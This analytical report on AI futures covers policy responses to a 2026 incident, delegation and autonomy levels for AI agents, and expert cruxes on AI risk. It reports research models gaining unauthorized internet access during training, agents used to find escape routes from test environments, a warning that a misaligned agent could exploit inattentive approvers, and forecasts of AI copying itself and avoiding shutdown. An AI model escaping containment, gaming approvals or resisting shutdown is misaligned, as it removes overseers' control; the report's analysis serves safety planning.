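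Attention was high. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" in August, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes AI company leaders calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

OpenAI acted first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. On 20 September, another research model gained limited internet access during training. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again.

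The federal government did much less. President Trump met technology leaders, who signed a voluntary accord, but he opposed a slowdown. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* reports his promise that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

| Response | Status by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Ended after about two weeks |
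| OpenAI's September training pause | Ended on 1 October, after 11 days |
| OpenAI's new security measures | In place, according to OpenAI |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with no legal force |
| California's lawsuit | No ruling yet |

The pauses were too short to change the pace of AI much. Even if they had stopped all progress at OpenAI, they would have delayed the company by about 25 days. That is a fifth of the doubling time if the time horizons METR measures double every four months.

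The security measures may last longer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its test environments, then fixed the weaknesses they found. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further vulnerabilities and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

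The lawsuit could have the most lasting effect because a court can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The fines alone would not force much change. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would bring the total to $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from misconduct, which could cost it more than the fines.

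### Public opposition and its effect on policy

Ortutay and Sanders report on an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Another poll that month, by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, suggests that people worry more about AI's effect on society than on themselves. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 per cent of respondents called AI bad for society, but respondents were almost evenly split on whether it was good for them personally. They most often rated hacking a high risk (73 per cent), followed by job losses (65 per cent). A third saw a high risk of human extinction.

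The Hugging Face attack may have contributed to the fear of hacking, but we would need answers to the same questions from before July to tell. The polls also do not show that most people want to stop AI. The Centre for Future Generations treats public backlash as an upstream driver and defines it as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. Many people who think AI is moving too fast would presumably prefer to slow it down rather than stop it.

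Opposition has affected election campaigns more visibly than federal policy. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech article on the second poll, says that AI and data centres became important topics in several races before the November elections. Some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the White House, particularly over its support for data centres. The White House rejected the criticism, even though 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

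About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres. If local officials respond by refusing permits, public opposition could slow AI without any warning shot or new AI law. Developers might move their data centres to places with less resistance.

### Caution, panic, secrecy or racing

An incident could lead to caution because it gives politicians something concrete to respond to, so they no longer have to defend costly rules against a danger nobody has seen. OpenAI's pauses fit this view, since the company gave up training time after its own systems misbehaved.

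Some people doubt that AI will give useful warnings, because weak systems may do too little damage to scare anyone and a system strong enough to seize power might succeed on its first attempt. *Preparing for a warning shot* considers a lack of useful warnings less likely than it once seemed, partly because AI is very good at some things and poor at others. The July incident supports this view, because the agents caused alarm while working on a test, without any apparent attempt to seize power.

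Fear can also lead to rushed laws. In "Decentralised Mayhem", one of the endings of CFG's Plateau scenario, criminals use an open-weight model for a wave of cyberattacks. Governments hastily ban the publication of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, but they cannot recall the weights already online. The ban would probably prevent some later misuse, though defenders would also lose access to new open models.

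Companies and governments may respond to an incident by hiding the next one. In CFG's Arms Race scenario, American officials discover that China has stolen AI models and keep the theft secret while they prepare to retaliate. Lawsuits could encourage similar secrecy among companies, because California is using figures that OpenAI gave to investigators. But the state also objects that OpenAI did not make those figures public, so staying silent also carries a legal risk. Protecting companies that report incidents promptly would give them a stronger reason to be open.

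The COVID-19 pandemic is a discouraging precedent. *What is a "warning shot"?* describes it as a possible warning about biological risks that exposed weaknesses in the global response and the need for more cooperation and investment. It is uncertain whether governments would respond effectively to a similar warning about AI.

An incident can even speed up a race if leaders conclude that a rival will exploit any pause. Trump cites competition with China as his reason for opposing a slowdown. But in the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of Americans said it was highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, far fewer than said so about keeping AI under human control.

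## How much is delegated to AI agents

Delegation is how much people and organisations let AI systems decide and act without approving each step. It partly determines how much harm a misbehaving AI agent can do. Delegation is separate from capability, which is what the systems can do, and adoption, which is how widely people use them. A hospital that has AI read every scan but requires a doctor to sign every report has high adoption but little delegation. A trading firm that lets one agent move its money overnight delegates a lot, even if nobody else in the industry uses AI.

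Scenario sets often blur these differences. The Centre for Future Generations' parameter for "economically useful agents" measures a capability. It is "yes" if agents can reliably do well-defined cognitive tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs. The Centre treats fast uptake and job losses as consequences of other parameters, so its nine parameters cannot distinguish a future in which employers let agents work alone from one in which they refuse.

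The Government Office for Science combines delegation with how widely people use AI on a single adoption axis. Its "Open Frontier" scenario scores 3 because AI use is concentrated in digital industries, though businesses in those industries often give agents a lot of access and autonomy. "Augmented Growth" scores 4 because adoption is wider, with around half of businesses using AI, even though organisations limit what agents may do alone and so may well delegate less than in "Open Frontier".

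### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the newer five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the role that remains for the user. To show that autonomy is a design choice, the paper describes how the same agent, with the same tools, would handle one request at every level. The request is to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

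| Level | User's role | What the agent does | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, and carries out its own suggestions only if the user approves | Suggests search terms and summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, which the user can take over at any time | Reads the reports while the user analyses the data |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Asks which research to explore further |
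| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or wants to do something consequential | Asks for a password and confirms the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision, while the user can only read its logs or switch it off | Delivers a finished report |

Advice and step-by-step approval both belong at level 1. Level 5 includes both review after the fact and no review at all, because users can read the logs but do not have to. This makes it too broad for scenarios. A bank that checks automated payments every morning can catch a fault within a day, while a bank that never checks might learn of it from customer complaints. Scenario builders could split level 5 into these two cases.

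The labels can also mislead, because different scales use the same word for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues in which a "consultant" is an AI system that helps only when a person asks. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent does most of the work. Morris and colleagues also expect autonomy to rise with capability, so their scale is less suitable for a future in which people deliberately limit the autonomy of capable agents.

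Even a well-defined level describes only how a developer designed an agent. If a tired approver accepts every request, a level 4 agent works at level 5 in practice. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could exploit this to win approval for risky actions. An agent's access to tools matters too. One that does calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy but can do little damage if its only tool is a calculator.

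Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's autonomy by first testing it without help, then gradually adding human involvement until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to capability. A scenario builder, however, wants to know how much involvement people insist on when the agent could manage without them.

### Two UK scenarios with the same capability

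Comparing the scenarios "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" comes close to isolating the effect of delegation, because both score 3 for capability. The Government Office for Science describes their AI in almost the same words, as able to do most tasks that a remote worker could, including projects that would take an experienced person a month.

| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
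|---|---|---|
| **Jobs** | Unemployment is stable, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of displaced workers find new jobs |
| **Control** | People set the strategy and review results for most tasks | Agents complete whole projects, and people approve only the main strategic decisions |
| **Dependence** | Many workers rely entirely on AI and struggle when it fails | Most users rely on two American companies, and AI in payment systems makes cyberattacks more dangerous |

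In the Augmented Growth scenario, law, public attitudes and practical obstacles keep people involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, pressure from new companies built around AI encourages slower businesses to accept the legal risks of automation. Job losses then reduce consumer spending enough to cancel out almost all the expected economic growth.

The comparison is not fully controlled, because the two scenarios also differ on the other five axes. Augmented Growth scores 5 for global cooperation, compared with 1 for Transformation Economy. Computing power is also scarcer in Augmented Growth, which limits how many agents employers can run. If jobs survive because of that shortage, building more data centres could lead to the mass unemployment described in Transformation Economy. A labour ministry would want to know how much of the difference in unemployment would remain if computing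 power were equally plentiful in both scenarios.

Keeping people involved does not guarantee control either. Workers in Augmented Growth gradually lose their skills, a particular worry in high-stakes industries. Someone who can no longer do a job without AI will find it hard to spot the AI's mistakes. In Transformation Economy, people still have the final say on strategy but overrule AI less and less, so human influence declines without anyone deciding to give it up.

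### AI as a normal technology

Some researchers expect delegation to grow slowly even if capability grows quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

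They argue that a better model changes society only after many further steps. Developers have to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step can happen only so fast, and a better model does not remove the limits on the later ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also argue that AI does good or harm only when someone deploys it, so governments and companies have many chances to decide what it may do.

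However, they do not want people to approve every action, and prefer other forms of oversight. They expect that approving every action would remove most of the benefit of automation, so the human would either start approving actions without scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor.

Use of generative AI has spread very quickly, but people do not yet rely on it for much of their work. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT grew from 100 million to 800 million weekly users more than four times as fast as mobile phone subscriptions grew after reaching 100 million. *AI normal technology* (2025), a blog post about an interview with Narayanan, cites his point that about 40 per cent of American adults use generative AI, but for only about an hour per working week. An hour is 2.5 per cent of a 40-hour week, so even if AI made that hour 20 per cent more productive, total output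 would rise by only 0.5 per cent.

Critics doubt that a slow start predicts much about what comes later. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. One of the guide's own examples suggests that barriers to use can fall quickly. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's reasoning models for almost a year, but use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. If an agent had similarly good defaults, users might delegate far more to it without having to learn anything.

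Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, considers self-improving AI central to the disagreement. According to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor think it would not lead to superintelligence, because a better design cannot overcome obstacles outside the AI system. This argument is persuasive about hospitals and courts, which have to satisfy patients, judges and regulators, but less so about AI developers, who can delegate research to their own agents straight away.

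It is also unclear what would prove the thesis wrong. The guide calls it almost tautological and says that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change readers' minds. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* offers a clearer test, saying that Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The test would need a definition of "worked", since people could disagree about whether an assistant that books trips but needs its user to approve every payment meets it.

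### How much autonomy users and firms grant

No published figure measures delegation across the whole economy, but several studies measure parts of it.

The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to outside tools and rated each on a five-level scale of autonomy. The Government Office for Science reports that between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces for finance increasingly let AI act on its own, for example by transferring assets or trading, instead of only reading data. This shows what the tools allow, but users may still have their agents ask before every trade.

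Anthropic studied how people used its programming agent, Claude Code, in 2025. It classified 79 per cent of conversations as automation, in which AI does the task, and 21 per cent as augmentation, in which it helps a person do it. Programming is unusually easy to delegate because tests can catch many mistakes. The percentages do not measure how carefully users checked the code afterwards.

The Government Office for Science reports that AI developers use AI to speed up key parts of their own research, but this does not show how many decisions they delegate to it.

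The available figures for businesses in general measure AI adoption. According to government statistics, only about a quarter of UK firms use AI, and fewer than a third of employees at those firms use it. Large businesses are far more likely to use it than mid-sized and very small ones. Adoption is a poor measure of delegation, since a company could run thousands of agents and still require approval for each step.

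A better measure would record how often agents ask for approval, how often people refuse, and how long they take to decide. Developers could collect much of this from their own products. If users approved 99.9 per cent of requests within two seconds, approval would probably be a formality.

### Whether competition makes delegation hard to reverse

The ratchet argument is that competition pushes companies to delegate more and then makes it hard for them to go back. Human review is slow and expensive, so a company that drops it can undercut its rivals. The Government Office for Science expects companies that embrace AI to outcompete slow adopters by a wide margin once AI is much cheaper than human labour. It also notes that some safety measures make users less competitive by slowing down their AI systems.

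This explains why delegation would rise, but a ratchet also needs something that stops it from falling. One possibility is the cost of rebuilding human oversight. Suppose a bank pays $c$ to have someone review a payment, and each error that slips through costs it $L$. If reviewers catch every error, the bank saves money by dropping review once the agent's error rate is below $c/L$. By then dismissing its reviewers, it adds a cost of $r$ per payment if it ever wants to rehire and retrain them. The two thresholds are

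$$p_{\text{drop}} = \frac{c}{L} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{restore}} = \frac{c + r}{L}$$

If reviewing a payment costs £2.50, an error costs £1,000 and rebuilding the team adds £2.50 per payment ($r$), the bank stops reviewing when the error rate falls below 0.25 per cent but resumes only when it rises above 0.5 per cent. At 0.4 per cent, the bank would keep reviewers it still has but would not replace those it has already dismissed. If a whole industry lost its skilled staff, $r$ could become very large. This partly happens in Transformation Economy, where companies stop hiring beginners and experienced professionals leave the workforce.

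Policy could limit delegation. In the same calculation, a liability law that doubled the bank's cost per error would halve both thresholds, so the bank would keep its reviewers for longer and bring them back sooner. A law requiring human approval would prevent banks from competing by dropping it, at least within one country. That law would still have to ensure that reviewers had the time and skill to find mistakes.

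Several kinds of evidence could test the ratchet argument:

- After a serious error, do companies bring back human approval, and is it still there a year later?
- Does delegation rise faster, and fall less often, in competitive markets than in public services or monopolies?
- How many deliberately planted errors do human approvers catch, and does the share fall over time?
- How well can staff do the work when their employer switches the agents off for a day?

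The argument would be much weaker if companies regularly restored human approval after errors. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 is little evidence either way, because the company stopped training its models instead of returning agents' work to people.

Whether Augmented Growth could last depends partly on how hard it is to reverse delegation to AI agents. The Government Office for Science warns that the social, legal and physical limits that keep people involved in that scenario may stop applying to more and more occupations by 2040. If companies then found it hard to take work back from AI agents, Augmented Growth would be more an earlier stage of Transformation Economy than an alternative to it.

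## Finding axes in expert disagreement

Scenario builders can look for axes in expert disagreements instead of listing drivers and voting on them. On this approach, a good axis is a question that informed people disagree about and whose answer would change what they do. For example, people who see AI as a normal technology and people who expect it to improve itself disagree about how quickly companies will hand work over to it, and they would prepare for different things.

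A crux is a question whose answer would change an expert's view on a larger question. For someone asking whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, one crux might be whether AI systems learn to avoid being shut down. Cruxes are promising as axes because a critical uncertainty has to be uncertain and important. If well-informed people still disagree after studying the same evidence, the answer is probably uncertain, and if their plans depend on the answer, the question is important.

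*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises behind opposing views of AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Only disputes over the factual and causal premises can become axes. A definitional dispute ends once both sides agree on their terms. A moral dispute, such as how much danger to accept in return for faster medical progress, can continue whatever happens, so no event would show which end of the axis the world is at.

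An uncertainty can serve as an axis even when experts agree on the odds. If every expert gave a war over Taiwan a one-in-four chance, anyone who buys chips would still have to plan for both outcomes.

### Maps of disagreement

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) contains a diagram of important and controversial hypotheses, with arrows between those that affect each other. One hypothesis is that AI could become an agent with its own goals even if nobody designs it that way. An arrow leads from this hypothesis to the problem of developers failing to give AI the goals they intend. Other hypotheses concern whether advanced AI will be a single integrated system or a collection of separate services. A researcher who expects separate services might worry less about one system seizing power and more about how the services interact.

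A diagram like this shows where people disagree, but not how much each disagreement matters. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which began publishing in 2021, developed the diagram into a software model that can include probabilities. A user can then vary one probability at a time and see how much the estimated risk changes. The result still depends on which hypotheses the modellers included and how they connected them.

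Sarma and colleagues, in their 2026 report for RAND, reduce the disagreement about AGI to three cruxes:

- **Capability:** can developers reach AGI by scaling up current methods, or do they need new ones?
- **Diffusion:** once AI reaches that level, how quickly does it transform the economy and society?
- **Takeoff:** how quickly does AI then improve further, and can outsiders see this in time to respond?

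They use these cruxes to explain four positions in the debate.

| Position | Capability | Diffusion | Takeoff | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current methods are enough, with small improvements | Probably fast | AI research by AI speeds it up | Invest urgently in safety and prepare for rapid change |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling helps, but some new designs are needed | Uncertain | Gradual | Build capacity steadily and watch key indicators |
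| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Current methods hit fundamental limits | Not specified | Too early to ask | Govern narrow AI and fund varied approaches |
| Economic sceptic | Progress may be fast | Slow | May happen in laboratories without reaching the economy | Separate capability from impact and respond to job losses as they appear |

The last column shows why these cruxes could make good axes: people who answer them differently would spend money on different things. But writing one scenario for each of the four camps would leave some futures out. Three yes-or-no cruxes have eight combinations, and none of the camps expects current methods to fail and a new one to bring a very fast takeoff.

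The three cruxes also differ in how soon anyone could know the answer. Sarma and colleagues would assess capability by checking whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle genuinely new tasks, and takeoff by tracking how much AI research AI systems do. They doubt that evidence will gradually settle the diffusion crux, because both sides can explain the current figures. Rapid sign-ups suggest low barriers to adoption, but the lack of a clear economic effect could mean either slow diffusion or the early stage of a large change. People's impressions are not much help either. Experienced programmers in a 2025 METR trial were 19 per cent slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

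Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the RAND report's text from the lead researcher's outlines. The human team revised the drafts and checked every citation, correcting some references to papers that did not exist. The team found no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction, and people had been debating all three cruxes for years. The greater risk is that the report omits a fourth crux. Revising drafts and checking citations catches false statements better than omissions, and language models, which learn from published text, may favour well-known disputes over ones that few people have written about.

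Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman turn disputed assumptions directly into scenarios. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site, they describe eight "AI worlds". These assumptions include whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or stays uneven, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on spreading AI through its economy. Three questions with two answers each would produce eight worlds.

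### An experiment with 22 forecasters

Maps based on published arguments cannot show whether answering a question would change anyone's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking opponents to search for cruxes together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 with 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well.

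The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the participants debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants spent ten minutes each on forecasts for 33 of these cruxes and about an hour each on four questions.

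| Group | Median risk estimate at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Part of this small convergence came from events outside the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the policy response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to take the risk more seriously than some participants had expected.

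Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. Researchers' views also often shift only a little when they work with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of such projects, about 34 per cent of participants said they had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

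The question expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For the median pair of one concerned and one sceptical participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent.

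The other questions show why disagreement alone is not enough to make a crux. The estimates in this table are group medians.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Sceptical: chance of "yes" | Effect of "yes" on estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing before AI is deployed | 80% | 10% | None for the median member of either group |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that there is a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | Concerned estimate falls to 2%; sceptical estimate does not change |
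| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | Sceptical estimate rises to 1%; concerned estimate barely changes |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | Concerned estimate rises to 40%; sceptical estimate rises to 0.2% |

The two groups disagreed strongly about whether the US government would require testing, but the answer would not have changed their estimates. One possible reason is that testing could make AI safer, but a government that requires it may have seen something alarming. On the alignment question, the groups gave the same probability but disagreed about whether the answer mattered. A scenario builder who looked only for differences in probability would choose the testing question and miss the alignment question.

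Some good cruxes would be useless as axes. Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about leading alignment researchers. These questions are useful to a forecaster because trusted colleagues would probably have a reason for changing their minds. But a planner can't prepare for a scenario in which superforecasters are more worried without knowing what worried them.

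Most of the disagreement was about events after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected 2045 to be the year when AI displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40 per cent for the concerned participant and 30 per cent for the sceptic. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which scenarios ending in 2030 can represent only through early signs.

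Rosenberg and colleagues name four long-term sources of disagreement. Three resemble common axes: when AI far surpasses people, how often it develops dangerous goals, and how well society responds. The fourth is whether killing every human would remain difficult even for very advanced AI. No axis in the earlier table of scenario sets covers this directly, though it would matter to anyone deciding how much to spend on shelters, vaccines or food reserves.

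### Why a good crux can leave the gap open

The answer to a question can matter to two experts without bringing their views much closer. In an invented example, expert A puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent, and expert B puts it at 1 per cent. A thinks the answer to a yes-or-no question about the next few years has a one-in-three chance of being "yes", while B thinks it has a one-in-ten chance.

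| | Now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Expert B | 1% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 19 | 25.4 | 14.4 |

If $p$ is the chance of "yes", the expected gap after the answer is

$$25.4p + 14.4(1-p)$$

With A's odds, this is about 18.1 points, 5 per cent less than now. With B's odds, it is 15.5 points, 18 per cent less. Yet both experts would change their estimates whatever the answer is, and a "yes" would more than quadruple B's.

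Each expert expects the other's estimate to move closer to their own. A's two possible future estimates, weighted by the odds A gives each, average 20 per cent, which is A's current estimate. If the average were different, A should change the current estimate today. But based on their own odds, A expects B's estimate to rise to 1.9 per cent on average, and B expects A's to fall to 16.5 per cent.

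Whether the experts converge also depends on how one measures the gap. A "yes" widens the gap in percentage points but narrows the ratio of A's estimate to B's from 20 to 6.5. Rosenberg and colleagues rank their questions using a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is often more significant than one from 15 to 18 per cent. The simple percentages in this example are therefore not directly comparable with their rankings.

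When choosing an axis, the size of the gap between experts' estimates matters less than whether an answer would change a decision. Suppose both experts would support licensing AI developers if the risk were above 3 per cent. A would support it whatever the answer, while B would support it only after a "yes". The question would then be useful for planning even if their estimates remained far apart. Closing a large gap, however, might not change any decision. One sceptic in the project thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity.

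### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) chose its axes first and then measured disagreement about them. Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, it received 362 responses from foreign policy experts, who used sliders from 0 to 100 to show where they expected the world to be in 2035. The first slider in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, runs from two or three actors able to build frontier AI to dozens able to do so independently, and the second runs from coherent to fragmented governance.

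Brandt and Segal report that 46 per cent of respondents expected concentration and 54 per cent expected wide distribution. Only 10 per cent chose a score between 40 and 60, so most had a clear view. On governance, more than 80 per cent scored coherence below 50, and the median score was 29. They do not report how many respondents fell into each of the four worlds, so the percentages below are rough estimates based on the assumptions that the two answers were unrelated and that exactly 80 per cent expected fragmentation.

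| | **Fragmented governance** | **Coherent governance** |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated frontier AI** | Contested Hegemony, 37% | Regulated Bipolarity, 9% |
| **Distributed frontier AI** | Fragmented Multipolarity, 43% | Inclusive Governance, 11% |

Concentration looks like an excellent axis, but respondents may be less divided on it than the survey results indicate. CFR's summary of the results suggests that the split reflects the scaling debate, because frontier AI will stay expensive if progress keeps requiring more computing power. Brandt and Segal also mention a less interesting explanation, that respondents understood "diffusion" differently. Someone who expects eight frontier developers could reasonably put the slider on either side of the middle. If many respondents had such numbers in mind, part of the split is about the definition and would disappear if CFR asked how many developers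 they expected.

The case for the governance axis is weaker. If fragmentation is nearly certain, it is a predetermined element, so CFR could have assumed it in every scenario and used its second axis for a question on which its experts disagreed.

Experts can agree on what is most likely without being certain of it. If every respondent gave coherent governance a 20 per cent chance, nearly all of their best estimates would fall on the fragmented side, but planners who assumed fragmentation would still have a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The respondents were also cautious about their own predictions, and more than 70 per cent thought a binding treaty or a serious accident would make governance more coherent. CFR's summary calls an accident the most likely trigger for change, but respondents were asked only how much each event would shift their estimates if it happened, not how likely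 it was.

The governance axis is therefore worth keeping, but coherent governance does not warrant half of the scenarios. A set with three fragmented futures and one coherent future would be closer to what the experts expect and would still test plans against a surprise. Another option is to redefine the ends of the axis by dividing it at a score of 30. About 52 per cent of respondents scored coherence below that, so the line would split them almost evenly. CFR would first have to describe what a score of 30 means, because respondents saw descriptions of only the two extremes. A concrete question, such as whether the United States and China have a binding agreement on frontier AI, would be easier to use.

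### Who was asked and what they all assumed

The main objection to finding axes this way is that cruxes depend on who takes part. CFR recruited respondents from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave their location, 84 per cent were in North America, and 41 per cent of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Only 32 per cent of this oldest group expected concentration, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49. About 57 per cent of respondents aged 35 to 64 expected concentration, so without the oldest group CFR would have reported a majority for the opposite side.

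Rosenberg and colleagues wanted strong disagreement, so they recruited sceptics who put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent and concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. The project is therefore weak evidence of what would change the mind of someone whose estimate is 5 per cent. Cottier and Shah's diagram in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* covers a narrower range of subjects. One reader commented that all the hypotheses seemed to be about the technical side. Scenarios based on them would have no axis for governments or companies.

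A broader group of experts would reduce these problems, but assumptions that everyone shares would still not show up as cruxes. Cottier and Shah say they left out several premises because AI safety researchers did not seem to dispute them. Two of these are that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal and that people will use AI in settings where a failure could be catastrophic. Sceptics outside the field might dispute both.

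Shared assumptions can also hide futures that the experts consider possible. The median participant in each of Rosenberg and colleagues' groups gave powerful AI about a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. Scenarios based only on the groups' disagreements might all include its arrival, leaving out the roughly 10 per cent chance that it doesn't arrive by then.

Scenario builders can look for such gaps by asking experts which premises they share and what they would do if each proved false. Sarma and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that investment and technical progress will largely continue, though perhaps at different rates. They accept that a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash could end this, but do not develop that scenario. In that case, they expect general innovation policy to matter more and the question of when AGI will arrive to matter less.

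## How the axes depend on one another

Experts' answers to different cruxes tend to be correlated. For example, the scaling maximalists that Sarma and colleagues describe think current methods are enough, and they also expect fast diffusion and a takeoff driven by automated research. The actual outcomes may be correlated too. Nova (2006), in *How to build foresight scenarios*, quotes instructions to reduce a list of uncertainties to "two orthogonal axes", but it is hard to find two questions about AI whose answers are independent of each other.

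### Fewer futures than cells

Suppose AI in 2030 is equally likely to have high or low capability, and equally likely to have wide or narrow use. If capability and use are unrelated, each of the four cells in the matrix has a 25 per cent chance. If more capable AI tends to be more widely used, the two matching cells (high with wide, low with narrow) are more likely than the other two.

For evenly split axes with two values, the correlation $\rho$ is the share of futures in which the axes match minus the share in which they do not. Each matching cell then has a probability of $(1+\rho)/4$, and each of the others has $(1-\rho)/4$. The effective number of scenarios is the number of equally likely scenarios that would contain the same amount of uncertainty. It is the exponential of the entropy, where $p_i$ is the probability of cell $i$:

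$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

| Correlation | High capability, wide use | High capability, narrow use | Low capability, wide use | Low capability, narrow use | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 2.4 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the builders still have to write four stories, but two of them hold nearly all the probability. Even without correlation, an axis has a similar effect if one end is much more likely than the other. If the Council on Foreign Relations' two axes are unrelated but fragmented governance has 80 per cent of the probability, the effective number of its four worlds is also about 3.3.

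Most scenario builders avoid probabilities, so they will not calculate the correlation between two axes. They can still estimate it by asking how often they would expect the axes to match. An answer of "about eight times in ten" amounts to a correlation of 0.6.

One remedy is to redefine the second axis so that it measures only what the first does not determine. The builders could ask whether use is wider or narrower than they would expect for AI of that capability, instead of whether it is wide or narrow. "Narrow" would then mean something different in a world of weak AI than in one of strong AI, but all four cells would be worth writing about.

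### Correlation, causation and conditional relevance

Two axes can be correlated even if neither affects the other. In the UK scenario "Open Frontier", a chip shortage causes both slow progress and openness, so a government in that world could not speed up AI by restricting open models.

A planner who only wants to know what to expect can rely on correlations between the axes. Someone choosing a policy needs to know which axes influence others, because a policy that changes one axis will change another only if the first influences the second.

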